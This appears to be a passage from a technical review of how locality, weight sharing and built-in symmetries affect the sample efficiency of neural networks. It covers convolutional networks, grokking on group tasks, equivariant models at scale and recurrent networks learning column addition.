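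A fully connected network trained with Adam needs at least d/10 examples, where d is the number of pixels, to have a 7/8 chance of misclassifying at most one image in eight. A convolutional network that fits its training data needs only five, and then makes no errors. With 1,000 pixels, that is at least 100 examples against five. The proof for the fully connected network uses the same idea as the theorem on invariant learners in the previous section. With too few examples, there is a good chance that some reordering of the pixels leaves the training set unchanged but turns a new image of one kind into the other.

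Li and colleagues chose these tasks to suit convolutional networks, so the size of the gap does not carry over to ordinary images. They also trained networks to classify 32-by-32 images by whether the first colour channel had a larger sum of squares than the second. Convolutional networks consistently did better on both random noise and CIFAR-10 photographs.

### Locality without sharing

Convolutional networks differ from fully connected ones in both locality and weight sharing, and sometimes locality alone explains their advantage. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz proved that gradient descent on a convolutional network can efficiently learn labeling rules that depend only on about log n consecutive bits at a fixed place in an n-bit input. Their proof doesn't use weight sharing, so it also applies to locally connected networks. A fully connected network must find the relevant bits among all possible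 sets of that size, and for some of these rules its initial gradients are too small for it to make progress unless the network is enormous.

One experiment used rows of n handwritten digits, labelling each row by whether the sum of its three middle digits was odd or even. The convolutional and locally connected networks did well at every length, while the fully connected network fell to chance with 19 digits. The locally connected network did clearly better than the convolutional one. The relevant digits were always in the middle, so the task had no shift symmetry that weight sharing could use. When the label depended on the first, middle and last digits, the fully connected network did best on short rows, and every network did poorly on long ones.

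Sharing does help when the relevant pattern can appear anywhere, as a cat can in a photograph. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, modelled an image as k patches of d numbers each. One randomly chosen patch contains a fixed pattern or its negative, and noise with variance σ² covers the whole image. The label is the pattern's sign.

The table below lists the number of examples needed, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. The last column uses σ = 1, so only the ratios between its entries are meaningful.

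| Network | Examples needed | With k = 10 and d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least σ²k²d | 10,000 |
| Locally connected | between σ²kd and σ²k(k + d) | 1,000 to 1,100 |
| Convolutional | at most σ²(k + d) | 110 |

A locally connected network has to learn the pattern separately in each patch, and only one example in k has the pattern in a given patch. If learning the pattern in one place would take about σ²d examples, the network therefore needs about σ²kd. A fully connected network also has to learn each patch's pattern separately, but it searches for each one in a space of about kd dimensions because its architecture doesn't specify where the patches begin and end. This multiplies the number of examples by k again. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the extra k in the figure for the convolutional network comes from their analysis of gradient descent, since the pattern itself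 has only d numbers.

The lower bounds hold for training procedures with the appropriate symmetries, such as gradient descent from Gaussian starting weights. The upper bounds come from a specially designed procedure with two training steps. It has the same kind of symmetry as the procedures in the lower bounds, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

### How the saving changes with the data

Real images contain parts made of smaller parts, with irrelevant space between them. Tomasini and Wyart (2024) built artificial data with this structure in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*. Each class generates a few features, each feature generates several smaller ones, and so on for L levels. Every informative feature comes with s0 blank elements and can move among them without changing the class. The researchers measured how many training examples a network needed to reach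 10% test error.

The number of training examples needed grew in proportion to (s0 + 1)^L for locally connected networks and (s0 + 1)² for convolutional networks. With two blanks for each feature (s0 = 2) and four levels (L = 4), these factors are 81 and 9. A first-layer weight in a locally connected network is always applied to the same small spot, which is non-blank in only a fraction 1/(s0 + 1)^L of the images, while a shared weight is applied to many spots in each image. Tomasini and Wyart could not explain why the factor for convolutional networks is a square. The two factors are equal when there are two levels, so the benefit of sharing here depends on the depth of the hierarchy.

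Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, calculated exactly how many examples weight sharing saves in a simpler setting. A convolutional network, the teacher, labels the inputs, and a second network, the student, learns to reproduce the labels. Each input has P positions with D numbers at each. Every training step uses a new example, so the number of steps equals the number of examples. If the positions are statistically independent and D is very large, a locally connected student goes through the same stages as a convolutional one but needs exactly P times as many examples. Simulations with D = 1,000 matched the theory closely.

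The student needed a number of examples proportional to D when its filter was as wide as the teacher's, and about D log D when its filter was wider. The wider filter needed more because training slowed down near a state symmetric between the filter and its mirror image, and only small random differences in the starting weights moved training away from that state.

Neighbouring parts of natural images tend to be similar, which weakens the case for sharing. Mori and Weber gave every pair of positions the same correlation, c, and added noise to the labels. When both students used the same small learning rate, the convolutional student's final error grew with c, while the locally connected student's error did not depend on c and was lower for any c above zero. When they chose the best learning rate for each student and each length of training, the locally connected student did better in short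 runs and the convolutional student did better in long ones. Sharing probably helps less when positions are correlated because P similar positions provide less information about the shared filter than P independent ones.

Other theoretical work also gives locality a large role. Mori and Weber cite a 2021 study of kernel methods by Favero and colleagues, which found that locality determined how fast the error fell as the training set grew, while translation invariance did not affect that rate. With enough data, a faster rate matters more than any constant factor. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) finds that a benefit of training with large step sizes persists in networks with small windows but no sharing or pooling. However, kernel methods keep their features fixed, so results about them may not carry over to networks that learn features, and *The Physics of Data and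 Tasks* (2025) lists the relative contributions of locality and sharing among the field's open questions.

### Must the sharing follow a symmetry?

Sharing can reduce overfitting even when it does not correspond to any symmetry. Behboodi and Cesa (2024), in *On the Sample Complexity of One Hidden Layer Networks*, studied the gap between a network's error on new cases and its error on the training data. For an equivariant network with one hidden layer, they proved that this gap is, with high probability, at most

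2·b·M1·M2/√m

plus a smaller term that depends on the chosen level of confidence. Here m is the number of training examples, b limits the length of the input vectors, and M1 and M2 limit the size of the weights in the two layers.

They then replaced the convolution with other ways of sharing the same number of weights. The bound stays the same if, for example, each output uses every weight once but assigns the weights to the inputs in its own arbitrary order. Such a layer is generally not equivariant under shifts. Schemes in which the copies of different weights overlap can have a worse bound.

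This does not make scrambled sharing as good as convolution. The bound limits only the gap between training error and test error, and a network with scrambled weights may be unable to fit the training data, in which case the gap would be small but both errors would be high. Behboodi and Cesa note that equivariance has its own advantage when the data and the task have the symmetry, a condition their bound does not assume.

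Locality multiplies the main term of the bound by √(O/|G|), where |G| is the size of the group and O is the largest number of windows that contain any one input. On a ring of 100 positions with a window of four, each input is in four windows, so the main term is multiplied by √(4/100), or 0.2. The main term is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples, so a local network needs only 1/25 as many examples to reach the same value. Behboodi and Cesa found that the bound tracked the measured gaps in their experiments with shallow networks, but they caution that bounds of this type generally predict the behaviour of deep networks poorly.

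### The cost of a wrong symmetry

Adly's ring showed that building in a wrong symmetry can do harm. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, calculate the lowest error possible with a wrong symmetry. When members of an orbit have different correct labels, an invariant classifier does best by choosing the most probable label in that orbit, and it misclassifies the members with other labels.

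In one example, a transformation such as a half-turn links two inputs that have different labels and occur with probabilities 0.3 and 0.4. An invariant classifier must give both inputs the same label, so its error rate is at least 0.3 however much data it receives. For digits, suppose that 6s and 9s each make up a tenth of the data, and that 6s look exactly like typical 9s after a half-turn. A classifier that gives every image the same label before and after a half-turn must then get at least 10% of all digits wrong. For tasks with numerical answers, the minimum error depends on how much the correct answers vary within each orbit, the set of inputs that the transformations link.

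The symmetry is right for some other digits, such as 0, which is still a 0 after a half-turn. With very few training examples, the benefit on those digits could outweigh the errors on 6s and 9s. As the training set grows, an unconstrained network can bring its error below 10%, but the constrained one cannot. The digit 4 is a third case because it doesn't look like any digit when upside down. Wang and colleagues call this case *extrinsic* equivariance. Earlier work found that it can help, and they show that it can also hurt.

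*The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) reports an extreme example from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error. The agent's network was built on the assumption that reflecting the camera image also reflects the correct action. The researchers then reflected the image at random at every step without changing the correct action. The agent could barely learn, while an agent with an ordinary convolutional network still learned a useful policy.

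Building in even a correct symmetry may help little in some settings. Shen, Nowara and Maser (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, trained networks without built-in rotational symmetry on randomly rotated examples from molecular tasks. Within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps, imperfections in the learned symmetry accounted for at most 2% of the error on held-out data. Networks with built-in symmetry often take more computing time per step, so those without it may reach a lower error with the same amount of computing.

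## Can an ordinary network learn a symmetry from the data alone?

Shen and colleagues' molecular networks learned rotational symmetry quickly, but they were trained on examples in every orientation. Most data show a symmetry only in part. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) compare this to a child's experience of handling toys in every position but seeing heavy furniture in only a few. They ask whether a network that has seen some classes of object in every pose can recognise another class in a pose missing from that class's training examples.

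### A digit that is never upright

Perin and Deny made N copies of every image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and rotated the copies in equal steps around the circle. They chose one digit, such as 5, and set aside all its upright images. They trained networks on 90% of the remaining images. The other 10% served as an ordinary test set, and the upright 5s tested whether the networks had learned the symmetry. The researchers repeated this for each of the ten digits.

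With eight angles, only about one in 80 images is missing from the training data, which include the other nine digits at all eight angles and the 5 at seven. A learner that had found the symmetry would need no more data to recognize an upright 5, because every upright 5 is a rotated copy of a tilted 5.

Perin and Deny trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and applies attention to them. All three did about as well on the ordinary test as on their training images, but considerably worse on the upright images of the missing digit. Training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

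Accuracy on the missing pose rose gradually with the number of angles until the networks succeeded. Perin and Deny's theory gives a simpler explanation for this than that the networks eventually learned what a rotation is.

### Why finer steps help

A very wide network in the lazy regime behaves like a kernel method. It predicts from an image's similarity to the training images, and the network's architecture determines the similarity measure.

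For a fully connected network, the similarity of two images of equal length depends only on their dot product, which stays the same when both images are rotated by the same angle. The similarity of two rotated copies of a digit image therefore depends only on how many rotation steps separate them. In a table of the similarities between all the copies, each row is the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the table a *circulant* matrix.

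Now add the rotated copies of a second digit. Give the two digits the labels +1 and −1, and suppose that their copies interleave evenly, so that the labels alternate around the circle. Let K be the similarity table for all 2N images and y the list of labels. If we remove image i and predict its label from the others, the size of the error is

|[K⁻¹y]_i| / [K⁻¹]_ii

A circulant matrix stretches each wave pattern around the circle by its own factor, called an eigenvalue and written λ. The alternating labels are the fastest possible wave, with eigenvalue λ_N, so K⁻¹y is just y/λ_N. The diagonal entries of K⁻¹ all equal the average of 1/λ over the 2N waves. The error is therefore

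(1/λ_N) / average(1/λ)

The smallest case has two digits and their half-turns, which makes four images. Let a be the similarity between an image and either image of the other digit, and b the similarity between an image and its own half-turn. Each image has similarity 1 to itself. The similarity matrix has eigenvalues 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice) and 1 − 2a + b. If one digit is labeled +1 and the other −1, the labels form an eigenvector with the last eigenvalue, and a prediction has the right sign if its error is below 1.

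| Similarity to the other digit (a) | Similarity to own half-turn (b) | Error on the missing image | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.51 | wrong digit |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.95 | barely right |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.46 | right |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | exactly right |

Lowering a moves the two classes apart, and raising b brings the points in each orbit closer together. Perin and Deny found both effects in real digits. For fully connected networks, λ_N rose with the distance between the centres of the two orbits, and the average of 1/λ rose as the orbits became smaller. A perfectly round 0 has an orbit of size zero, because rotation does not change it.

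With eight angles, the 5s closest to upright in the training data are tilted by 45 degrees, and an upright 5 may share fewer dark pixels with them than with an upright 3. With 64 angles, the closest 5s are tilted by less than six degrees and look almost the same as the upright one. The network can then recognise the missing upright 5 from neighbouring images, without connecting it to a 5 lying on its side. Perin and Deny saw no sudden jump in accuracy that would suggest the network had made that connection.

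Real digits do not interleave evenly, so their similarity tables are not exactly circulant. Perin and Deny averaged the entries along each diagonal to make them circulant, though they admit this step has no justification in advance. The formula still tracked the exact kernel error over many pairs of digits. A version for all ten digits, with 13 images of each, tracked the accuracy of a trained network of ordinary width as the number of angles grew.

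The theory also covers networks with a built-in symmetry. If a convolutional network averages over all positions at the end, it gives the same output for a shifted image as for the original. This corresponds to the last row of the table, where b = 1 and the error is zero. Without the final averaging, the output is not guaranteed to stay the same, even for shifts. On rotated digits, the network with averaging made surprisingly small but nonzero errors. Perin and Deny speculate that this is because rotated copies of a digit have similar local details.

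They conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that isn't built into their architecture. This conclusion is broader than their evidence, as they partly acknowledge. Their theory describes the lazy regime, and they say networks whose features change during training might learn and extend symmetries in at least some cases. Small arithmetic tables are a good place to look for such cases.

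### A rule that arrives late

In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p, as on a clock. With p = 12, 9 + 5 = 2. In 2022, Power and colleagues trained small networks on some of the pairs in a modular addition table. The networks soon memorised these pairs but did no better than chance on the rest. Much later in training, their accuracy on the rest jumped to nearly 100%. The researchers called this *grokking*.

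Hwang and Park (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* that the network acquires the symmetries of the task during the delay. In their main arithmetic experiments, they trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs in the table for p = 113. They also studied subtraction, multiplication and three other modular formulas, the distances between points in six kinds of graph, and comparisons such as "John is older than Mary".

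They use "symmetry" more loosely than the orbit argument requires. Swapping x and y is a reversible transformation that leaves x + y unchanged, so it is a symmetry in the strict sense, but associativity, (x + y) + z = x + (y + z), is a law that connects several sums. For graphs, they apply the word to the fact that distances add up along a shortest path, and for comparisons they apply it to transitivity (if John is older than Mary and Mary is older than Ann, John is older than Ann).

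To measure how badly a network violates a law, Hwang and Park compare two predictions that the law requires to be equal. For commutativity these are the network's probabilities for each possible answer to x + y and to y + x. If p and q are the two lists of probabilities, the violation is

½ [Σ p log(p/q) + Σ q log(q/p)]

The violation is zero if the network predicts the same probabilities for x + y and y + x. If it gives 90% to one answer and 10% to another for x + y, and swaps those probabilities for y + x, the violation is about 1.76. For associativity, the measure compares two ways of reaching the same total. For graphs, it combines the predicted distances from A to B and from B to C and compares the result with the predicted distance from A to C, where B lies on a shortest path from A to C.

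They describe three stages of training. First, the network memorises the training pairs. Then the symmetry violation falls while the training error stays near zero, and accuracy on unseen pairs rises to 100%. Last, the vectors that represent the inputs form an orderly shape, which for modular addition is a set of circles.

In 20 runs per task, runs with a violation below a certain level had solved the task and runs above it had not, with some overlap. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a network that answers every question correctly and confidently must satisfy every law of the task, so a low violation is partly just a sign of success.

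Their interventions give better evidence about causes. Hwang and Park added the violation to the training loss, so that gradient descent reduced it directly. The network then generalised sooner than it did with ordinary training or with penalties that only encourage simple geometry. The largest gain, up to a factor of 100, came in a separate experiment in which a fully connected network trained on 80% of the pairs without the usual penalty on large weights (weight decay). This loss supplies a law that the network would otherwise have had to find, so the speed-up shows that being given the law helps, but not whether an unaided network generalises because it finds the law.

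Commutativity alone could not explain full success, because with 30% of the table in the training set, only about 30% of unseen pairs have their mirror image there. The shift symmetry described earlier is much larger. Shifts of both x and y put all 12,769 pairs in a single orbit, so a learner with that symmetry built in would need only one example.

### Rival explanations of the delay

In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) use the task's symmetry to derive where a network has to end up. Their main task is the multiplication table of the 120 ways to reorder five objects, where "multiplying" means doing one reordering after another. They trained on 40% of the 14,400 pairs. Over 20 runs, the networks memorised the training set within 400 steps but typically took 64,050 steps to reach 95% accuracy on the remaining pairs.

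Each reordering enters the network as a one-hot vector with 120 entries. Representation theory, which describes group elements by matrices, splits this 120-dimensional space into parts much as Fourier analysis splits a sound into frequencies. Jeong and colleagues prove that only combinations of whole parts respect the symmetry of the table. They also require the combination to keep all 120 reorderings distinct. The smallest combinations that meet both conditions have 16 dimensions, and there are exactly two of them.

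When the researchers confined the network's input and output weights to one of these 16-dimensional spaces, the typical time fell from 64,050 steps to 150, and the network generalised before it had fitted its training set. They also confined the inputs to a part that records only whether a reordering is even or odd. These inputs determine only whether the answer is even or odd, which leaves 60 candidates, so the network's accuracy over the whole table cannot exceed one in 60 however long it trains. Trained networks did not exceed the limits calculated this way.

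Networks trained without intervention also moved their weights towards one of the 16-dimensional spaces. By the end of training, that space typically held about 90% of the input weights, measured by squared size, compared with 13% for random weights. Pushing the weights towards such a space during training made networks generalise earlier, while an equally large push in a random direction had little effect. On these tasks, the results support the idea that the delay is the time a network takes to find a structure fixed by the symmetry. The method needs the full multiplication table in advance, so it can't shorten the delay on a problem whose rule is unknown.

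Other explanations rely less on symmetry. Some researchers propose that a network that starts with large weights can memorise first, and that weight decay then slowly moves it towards a solution with smaller weights. Varma and colleagues suggest that a circuit that follows the rule eventually replaces one that memorises, because it is more efficient. Kumar and colleagues point to a late transition from lazy to rich training, and others to instabilities in the optimiser or in the computer's arithmetic.

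Weight decay is not essential, since Hwang and Park's fully connected network reached perfect accuracy without it. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) also analyses a simple model that groks without weight decay. In that model, the starting weights, signal strength, regularisation and number of examples per dimension together determine whether generalisation is delayed. The model can have nearly the right weight on the useful feature and still make errors because of leftover weight on irrelevant features.

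*Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a review, notes that even linear models can grok, and that theorists can predict how long this takes from the sample size, the regularisation and the problem's geometry. A late jump in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a network has discovered a symmetry. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) notes that there is no unified explanation of grokking yet. Symmetry seems best at explaining which solution a network reaches on a group task, while weight size and the training regime help to explain how long it takes to reach it.

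### Why the pairs recover and the pose does not

Training length probably doesn't explain the difference between the two results. If Perin and Deny used the standard 60,000 training digits, 1,000 passes with eight angles amount to more than 400 million images. Hwang and Park's longest runs, 100,000 passes over 3,831 pairs, total about the same.

The choice of held-out examples matters more. In the modular table, the missing pairs are scattered at random. Each number appears in first place in about 34 training pairs and in second place in about 34 more, so both parts of every test question appear in training. The network also receives the two parts as separate symbols. An upright 5 is likewise a new combination of a familiar digit and a familiar pose, but the network receives only pixels, so it would have to learn that digit and pose vary independently.

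The gap in the digit data is also systematic. The closest equivalent in the table would be leaving out a whole row, that is, every sum that begins with 40. A network with separate weights for the two places would then fail for the same reason as the networks that had never seen Y and Z. Shintani's small transformer also failed on sums that differed systematically from its training sums. Grokking experiments have mostly tested whether networks can fill in randomly omitted entries, which is easier than extending a symmetry to a region with no examples.

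Similarity also plays a different role in the two tasks. With one-hot numbers, the training pairs most like 40 + 50 are those that share the 40 or the 50, and all of them have different answers. Similarity therefore doesn't help with any unseen pair, and a network has to build new features to generalise. In the digit data, similarity gives the right answer for nearly every image. A network can score highly on the ordinary test by treating each tilted 3 as a separate pattern, and the training loss doesn't reward it for linking them. This is an interpretation that neither experiment tests directly. A digit experiment in a strongly rich regime, with heavy weight decay, would help separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the training regime.

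### Learning the symmetry along with the task

Perin and Deny's networks had to learn both the rotations and the digits with the same weights, whereas other methods reserve some adjustable parameters for the symmetry.

Augerino, a method from *Learning Invariances in Neural Networks* (Benton, Finzi and colleagues, 2020), learns a symmetry through data augmentation. It rotates each training image by a random angle between −θ and θ before passing it to the network, and adjusts θ by gradient descent together with the ordinary weights. The angle is εθ, where ε is a random number between −1 and 1, so the error changes smoothly with θ, as gradient descent requires. At test time, Augerino averages the network's predictions over several random rotations.

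Training error alone hardly favours a wider range of rotations, so Benton and colleagues added a small reward for larger values of θ. While the rotations preserve the labels, the error hardly changes and the reward increases θ. Once the range is wide enough that a 6 starts to look like a 9, the error rises steeply and θ stops growing. The exact size of the reward therefore mattered little in their experiments.

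On digits rotated at random, the method learned to use all rotations and reached 98.9% accuracy. On pictures of two video game characters, where the label also depended on whether the character was upright or upside down, it learned to use rotations of up to about 45 degrees each way. When the task was to predict the angle by which a photograph of a face had been rotated, it learned to use no rotation. A network with full rotational symmetry built in cannot do the last two tasks, because it gives the same answer for every angle.

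In principle, Augerino would also fill the gap in Perin and Deny's data. The digits seen at every angle would let the range of rotations grow, and the method would then make upright 5s by rotating tilted ones. But its designers have to supply the list of possible transformations. For images, these are shifts, rotations, scalings and shears, and Augerino learns only how much of each to use.

Zhou, Knowles and Finn (2020), in *Meta-Learning Symmetries by Reparameterization*, start with less. They write all the weights of a layer as one long list W and factor it as

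W = U·v

where v is a short list of free numbers and U is a table that determines which weights use which of those numbers. For the convolution with four inputs and three outputs described earlier, U has a row for each of the twelve weights and a column for each of the two free numbers, with a 1 wherever a weight equals that number and 0s elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues prove that a suitable U can express the weight sharing for any finite group.

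The method learns U from many related tasks. For each task, it keeps U fixed and adjusts v on a few training examples. It then measures the error on other examples from the same task and changes U to reduce it. This favors a U that helps the network generalize from few examples. On a new task, U stays fixed and the network learns only v.

In one test, each task used a different filter of width three, and the network saw only one input and its output before being tested. With plenty of examples for each earlier task, a fully connected layer with a learned U had an error of 0.00, the same as a convolutional layer. A fully connected layer that had learned only good starting weights from the same tasks had an error of 3.4. The learned weights showed the diagonal stripes of a convolution. When the shift symmetry held only approximately, the learned pattern had an error of 0.05, compared with 0.53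 for a true convolution.

On tasks with rotational symmetry, Zhou and colleagues started from a convolutional layer and learned the rest. The error was 0.004, compared with 0.504 for the same layer without a learned U. These are good results from one example, but the network had already learned U from earlier tasks. They say that the method suits symmetries shared by a whole family of tasks, and that quickly finding a symmetry specific to one task needs further research. The table U also needs a lot of computing resources for large layers, and it grows with every finer step of rotation that it has to represent.

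Bayesian methods can also choose a symmetry from the training data. They score a model by the probability that it would produce the training labels if its weights were drawn at random. A model with the right symmetry spreads its probability over fewer labellings, so it assigns more to the correct one. Benton and colleagues note that this score is usually too hard to compute for deep networks. Perin and Deny consider the approach promising. They also mention networks that learn from pairs of images before and after a transformation, and that partly generalise the transformation to new classes of object.

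### Augmentation or built-in symmetry?

Two simple options for a known symmetry are to build it into the network or to show it in the data by augmentation. Augmentation can work very well when it covers every class. According to *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025), Gerken and Kessel showed in 2024 that equivariance can emerge from augmentation alone. Perin and Deny add that the theory concerns averages over many trained networks and holds even for inputs unlike the training data. The guarantee is weaker for a single network. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that vision models became more equivariant with more data, larger size and better training. However, they were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the difference was greater for unfamiliar kinds of images.

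Some data already contain similar patterns in different orientations, which serves as augmentation. In *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026), convolutional networks that sharpened images of turbulent flow in a channel became more equivariant as the training set grew, without artificial rotations. The effect was stronger in the middle of the channel than near its wall, presumably because a wall gives the flow a preferred direction.

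*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared two transformers on predicting how rigid objects move and collide. The laws of motion do not depend on where the scene is or how it is turned, provided that gravity turns with it. One model was an equivariant transformer, which had this symmetry built in, and the other was a plain transformer. With few training examples, the equivariant transformer did much better. Data augmentation closed the gap completely, but only after the plain transformer had trained on the same examples thousands of times, with a fresh random transformation each time.

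The comparison changed when data were unlimited and computation was the constraint. Augmentation can't help in that setting, because every example is already new. The equivariant transformer had about half the error of the plain one at every budget from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations, so its advantage did not fade as the networks grew within that range. Brehmer and colleagues warn that their largest budget is about a millionth of what the largest language models used at the time, and that two networks with the same number of operations could differ as much as tenfold in training time.

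Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of building symmetry into a network grew with scale. They trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. When data were the limiting factor, the error was proportional to 1/D^β, where D is the amount of data and β depends on the architecture.

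| Network | β | Fall in error with ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotational symmetry | 0.31 | 2.0-fold | 9.4 times as much |
| EGNN (carries vectors that turn with the molecule) | 0.39 | 2.5-fold | 5.9 times as much |
| GemNet-OC (uses distances and angles) | 0.50 | 3.2-fold | 4.0 times as much |
| eSEN (carries more complex geometric features) | 0.75 | 5.6-fold | 2.5 times as much |

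A fixed multiple of extra computation can make up for a constant advantage, like the one Brehmer and colleagues measured, but not for a difference in β, because that gap widens as the data increases. These networks also differ in how much geometric information they use, which seems to matter as much as symmetry. GemNet-OC uses the simplest kind of feature, quantities that rotation leaves unchanged, and still improves faster than EGNN, probably because each of its messages combines information from four atoms at once.

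Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the unconstrained network the symmetry through the training loss, using five rotated copies of every molecule. This raised β slightly but took six times as much computation per example, and the rate of improvement per unit of computation did not change. In a separate test that trained on 1% of the data repeated 100 times, augmentation prevented overfitting and worked about as well as fresh data, but eSEN's lead over the augmented network kept growing.

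These findings fit with those of Shen and colleagues, who traced at most 2% of the error to imperfectly learned symmetry. A network can therefore learn the rotations almost completely and still perform much worse than an equivariant one. The equivariant network's remaining advantage may come from how its layers represent directions and angles, but Ngo and Ravanbakhsh say that no theory yet explains it. Having fewer directions of variation to learn can't be the only cause, since a molecule with n atoms has about 3n of them and rotational symmetry removes only three.

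Smaller studies have given mixed results. *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) compared two versions of the same architecture, one with exact symmetry built in and one trained with data augmentation, at predicting properties of small molecules. The equivariant version improved faster as data grew, but the augmented version was sometimes more accurate when data were scarce, contrary to the usual expectation. In fluid simulation, *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026) found that equivariance helped most with small networks and small data sets and mattered less as both grew. These simulations run the network at every grid point, so it has to be small, and built-in symmetry is useful there regardless of how much it helps at larger scales.

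## Why can a small recurrent network learn addition from short numbers?

Column addition is a good test of weight sharing because we know the rule exactly and can count its cases. The count shows how much a learner gains from treating all columns alike, and why training on short numbers can be enough to learn the rule.

### One bit of memory and 200 cases

To add 478 and 256 on paper, we start with the units, where 8 + 6 = 14, so we write 4 and carry 1. In the tens column, 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so we write 3 and carry 1. In the hundreds column, 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 734.

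Each column of an addition combines two digits, a and b, with an incoming carry, c. We write the last digit of a + b + c, and the outgoing carry is 1 if the total is 10 or more and 0 otherwise. The largest possible total is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry never exceeds 1 and one bit of memory is enough for numbers of any length. The rule fits in a table with 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 entries.

A *finite-state machine* is a procedure that reads its input step by step and has a fixed number of memory states. Column addition is one with two states, "no carry" and "carry 1". Of the 100 digit pairs, 45 add up to more than 9 and always produce a carry, 45 add up to less than 9 and never produce one, and 10 add up to exactly 9 and produce a carry only if one came in.

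Two states are enough only if we start from the units digit. If we started from the left, we might need the last digits of the numbers to write the first digit of the sum, since 499 + 500 = 999 but 499 + 501 = 1,000.

### Counting the cases in three-digit sums

Suppose a learner has to add any two numbers from 000 to 999. How many cases it must learn depends on what it stores.

| What the learner stores | Cases for three-digit numbers | New cases for a fourth digit |
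|---|---|---|
| The answer to every pair of whole numbers | 1,000,000 | 99,000,000 |
| A separate rule for each column | 100 + 200 + 200 = 500 | 200 |
| One rule for all columns | 200 | 0 |

The units column has only 100 cases because no carry enters it.

A learner with one shared rule also learns more from each sum, because every three-digit sum contains three examples of the rule. After 500 randomly chosen sums, it has on average seen all but one of the rule's 200 cases. A learner with a separate rule for each digit position is still missing about 34 of its 500 cases, and a learner that stores whole sums is missing more than 99.9% of the million possible sums.

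The difference between one rule and three is modest for three-digit numbers but decisive once there is a fourth column. The million-entry table has no entry for 1,000 + 1,000. If each column has its own rule, any rule for the thousands column fits the training sums equally well. Only the learner with a single rule already has an answer for every case in the thousands column.

A single rule works for every column because addition has a symmetry. Since 47 + 38 = 85, we know that 470 + 380 = 850, and in general f(10n, 10m) = 10·f(n, m), where f(n, m) = n + m. Moving both numbers one column to the left moves the answer one column to the left, much as shifting an image shifts the output of a convolution. But each output of a convolutional layer depends only on a fixed window of the input, while a carry can travel any distance. In 9,999 + 1, it crosses every column. A recurrent network also shares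 weights across columns, and its memory lets it pass the carry from one column to the next.

If a network doesn't share one rule across columns, the number of things it must learn grows with the length of the numbers. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) builds its training sets from templates and needs 2ℓ of them to add two ℓ-bit numbers, or 200 for 100-bit numbers. A single binary column rule has 8 cases at any length, one for each combination of two input bits and a carry. *Learning Numeracy* (2019) notes that earlier feedforward adders, which have no recurrence, worked only at the number of bits they were trained on.

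### A network with as many memory units as digits

Dawes and colleagues tested whether a very small recurrent network would find the shared rule. They used a *GRU*, a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of its memory it overwrites at each step. It had one layer, with the number of memory units equal to the base. The base-5 network therefore had five memory units and, counting the output layer, only about 200 weights, which is very few for storing the answers to thousands of separate sums.

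The network received the digits in an interleaved order: the units digit of each number, then a placeholder where it had to answer, then the two tens digits, another placeholder, and so on. According to *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples* (2015), a network that adds numbers written on a grid must learn the table of digit sums, the movements over the grid, and the idea of a carry. The interleaved order removes the need to learn the movements. The network still needs more than one bit of memory within a column, because after the first digit it has to hold both that digit and the carry.

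The training set contained every pair of three-digit numbers, with each digit encoded as a one-hot vector. The network was trained on the whole set 2,500 times, and the researchers repeated each experiment from ten random starts.

| Base | Three-digit pairs | Cases in the shared column rule | Pairs per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 729 | 18 | 40.5 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 32 | 128 |
| 5 | 15,625 | 50 | 312.5 |

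With the ordinary carry, the networks were almost perfect on six-digit numbers, twice the training length, and remained highly accurate up to ten digits, the longest length tested. Dawes and colleagues attribute this result to the symmetry of the carry, the sharing of weights over time and the interleaved order. They also trained networks on unusual but valid carries, which were often harder to learn.

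The experiment is good evidence of length generalisation, but it does not show how accuracy depends on the number of training examples, because the training set always contained every three-digit pair. In base 5, 17 well-chosen sums could in principle cover all 50 cases, since each sum covers three, but the network trained on 15,625 sums, 2,500 times each.

Accuracy on long numbers rose with the base, from base 3 to base 5, and Dawes and colleagues suggest that the larger bases benefited from more examples per case. That is plausible, but the memory also grew from three units to five, and the number of weight updates, with 32 sums per update, grew from about 57,500 to 1.2 million.

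They also did not train a network without recurrence on the same sums; the LSTM they tried is recurrent too. The older feedforward adders suggest how such a comparison would turn out, but they differ from the recurrent network in many other ways. The case for crediting weight sharing therefore rests mainly on the argument about the fourth column.

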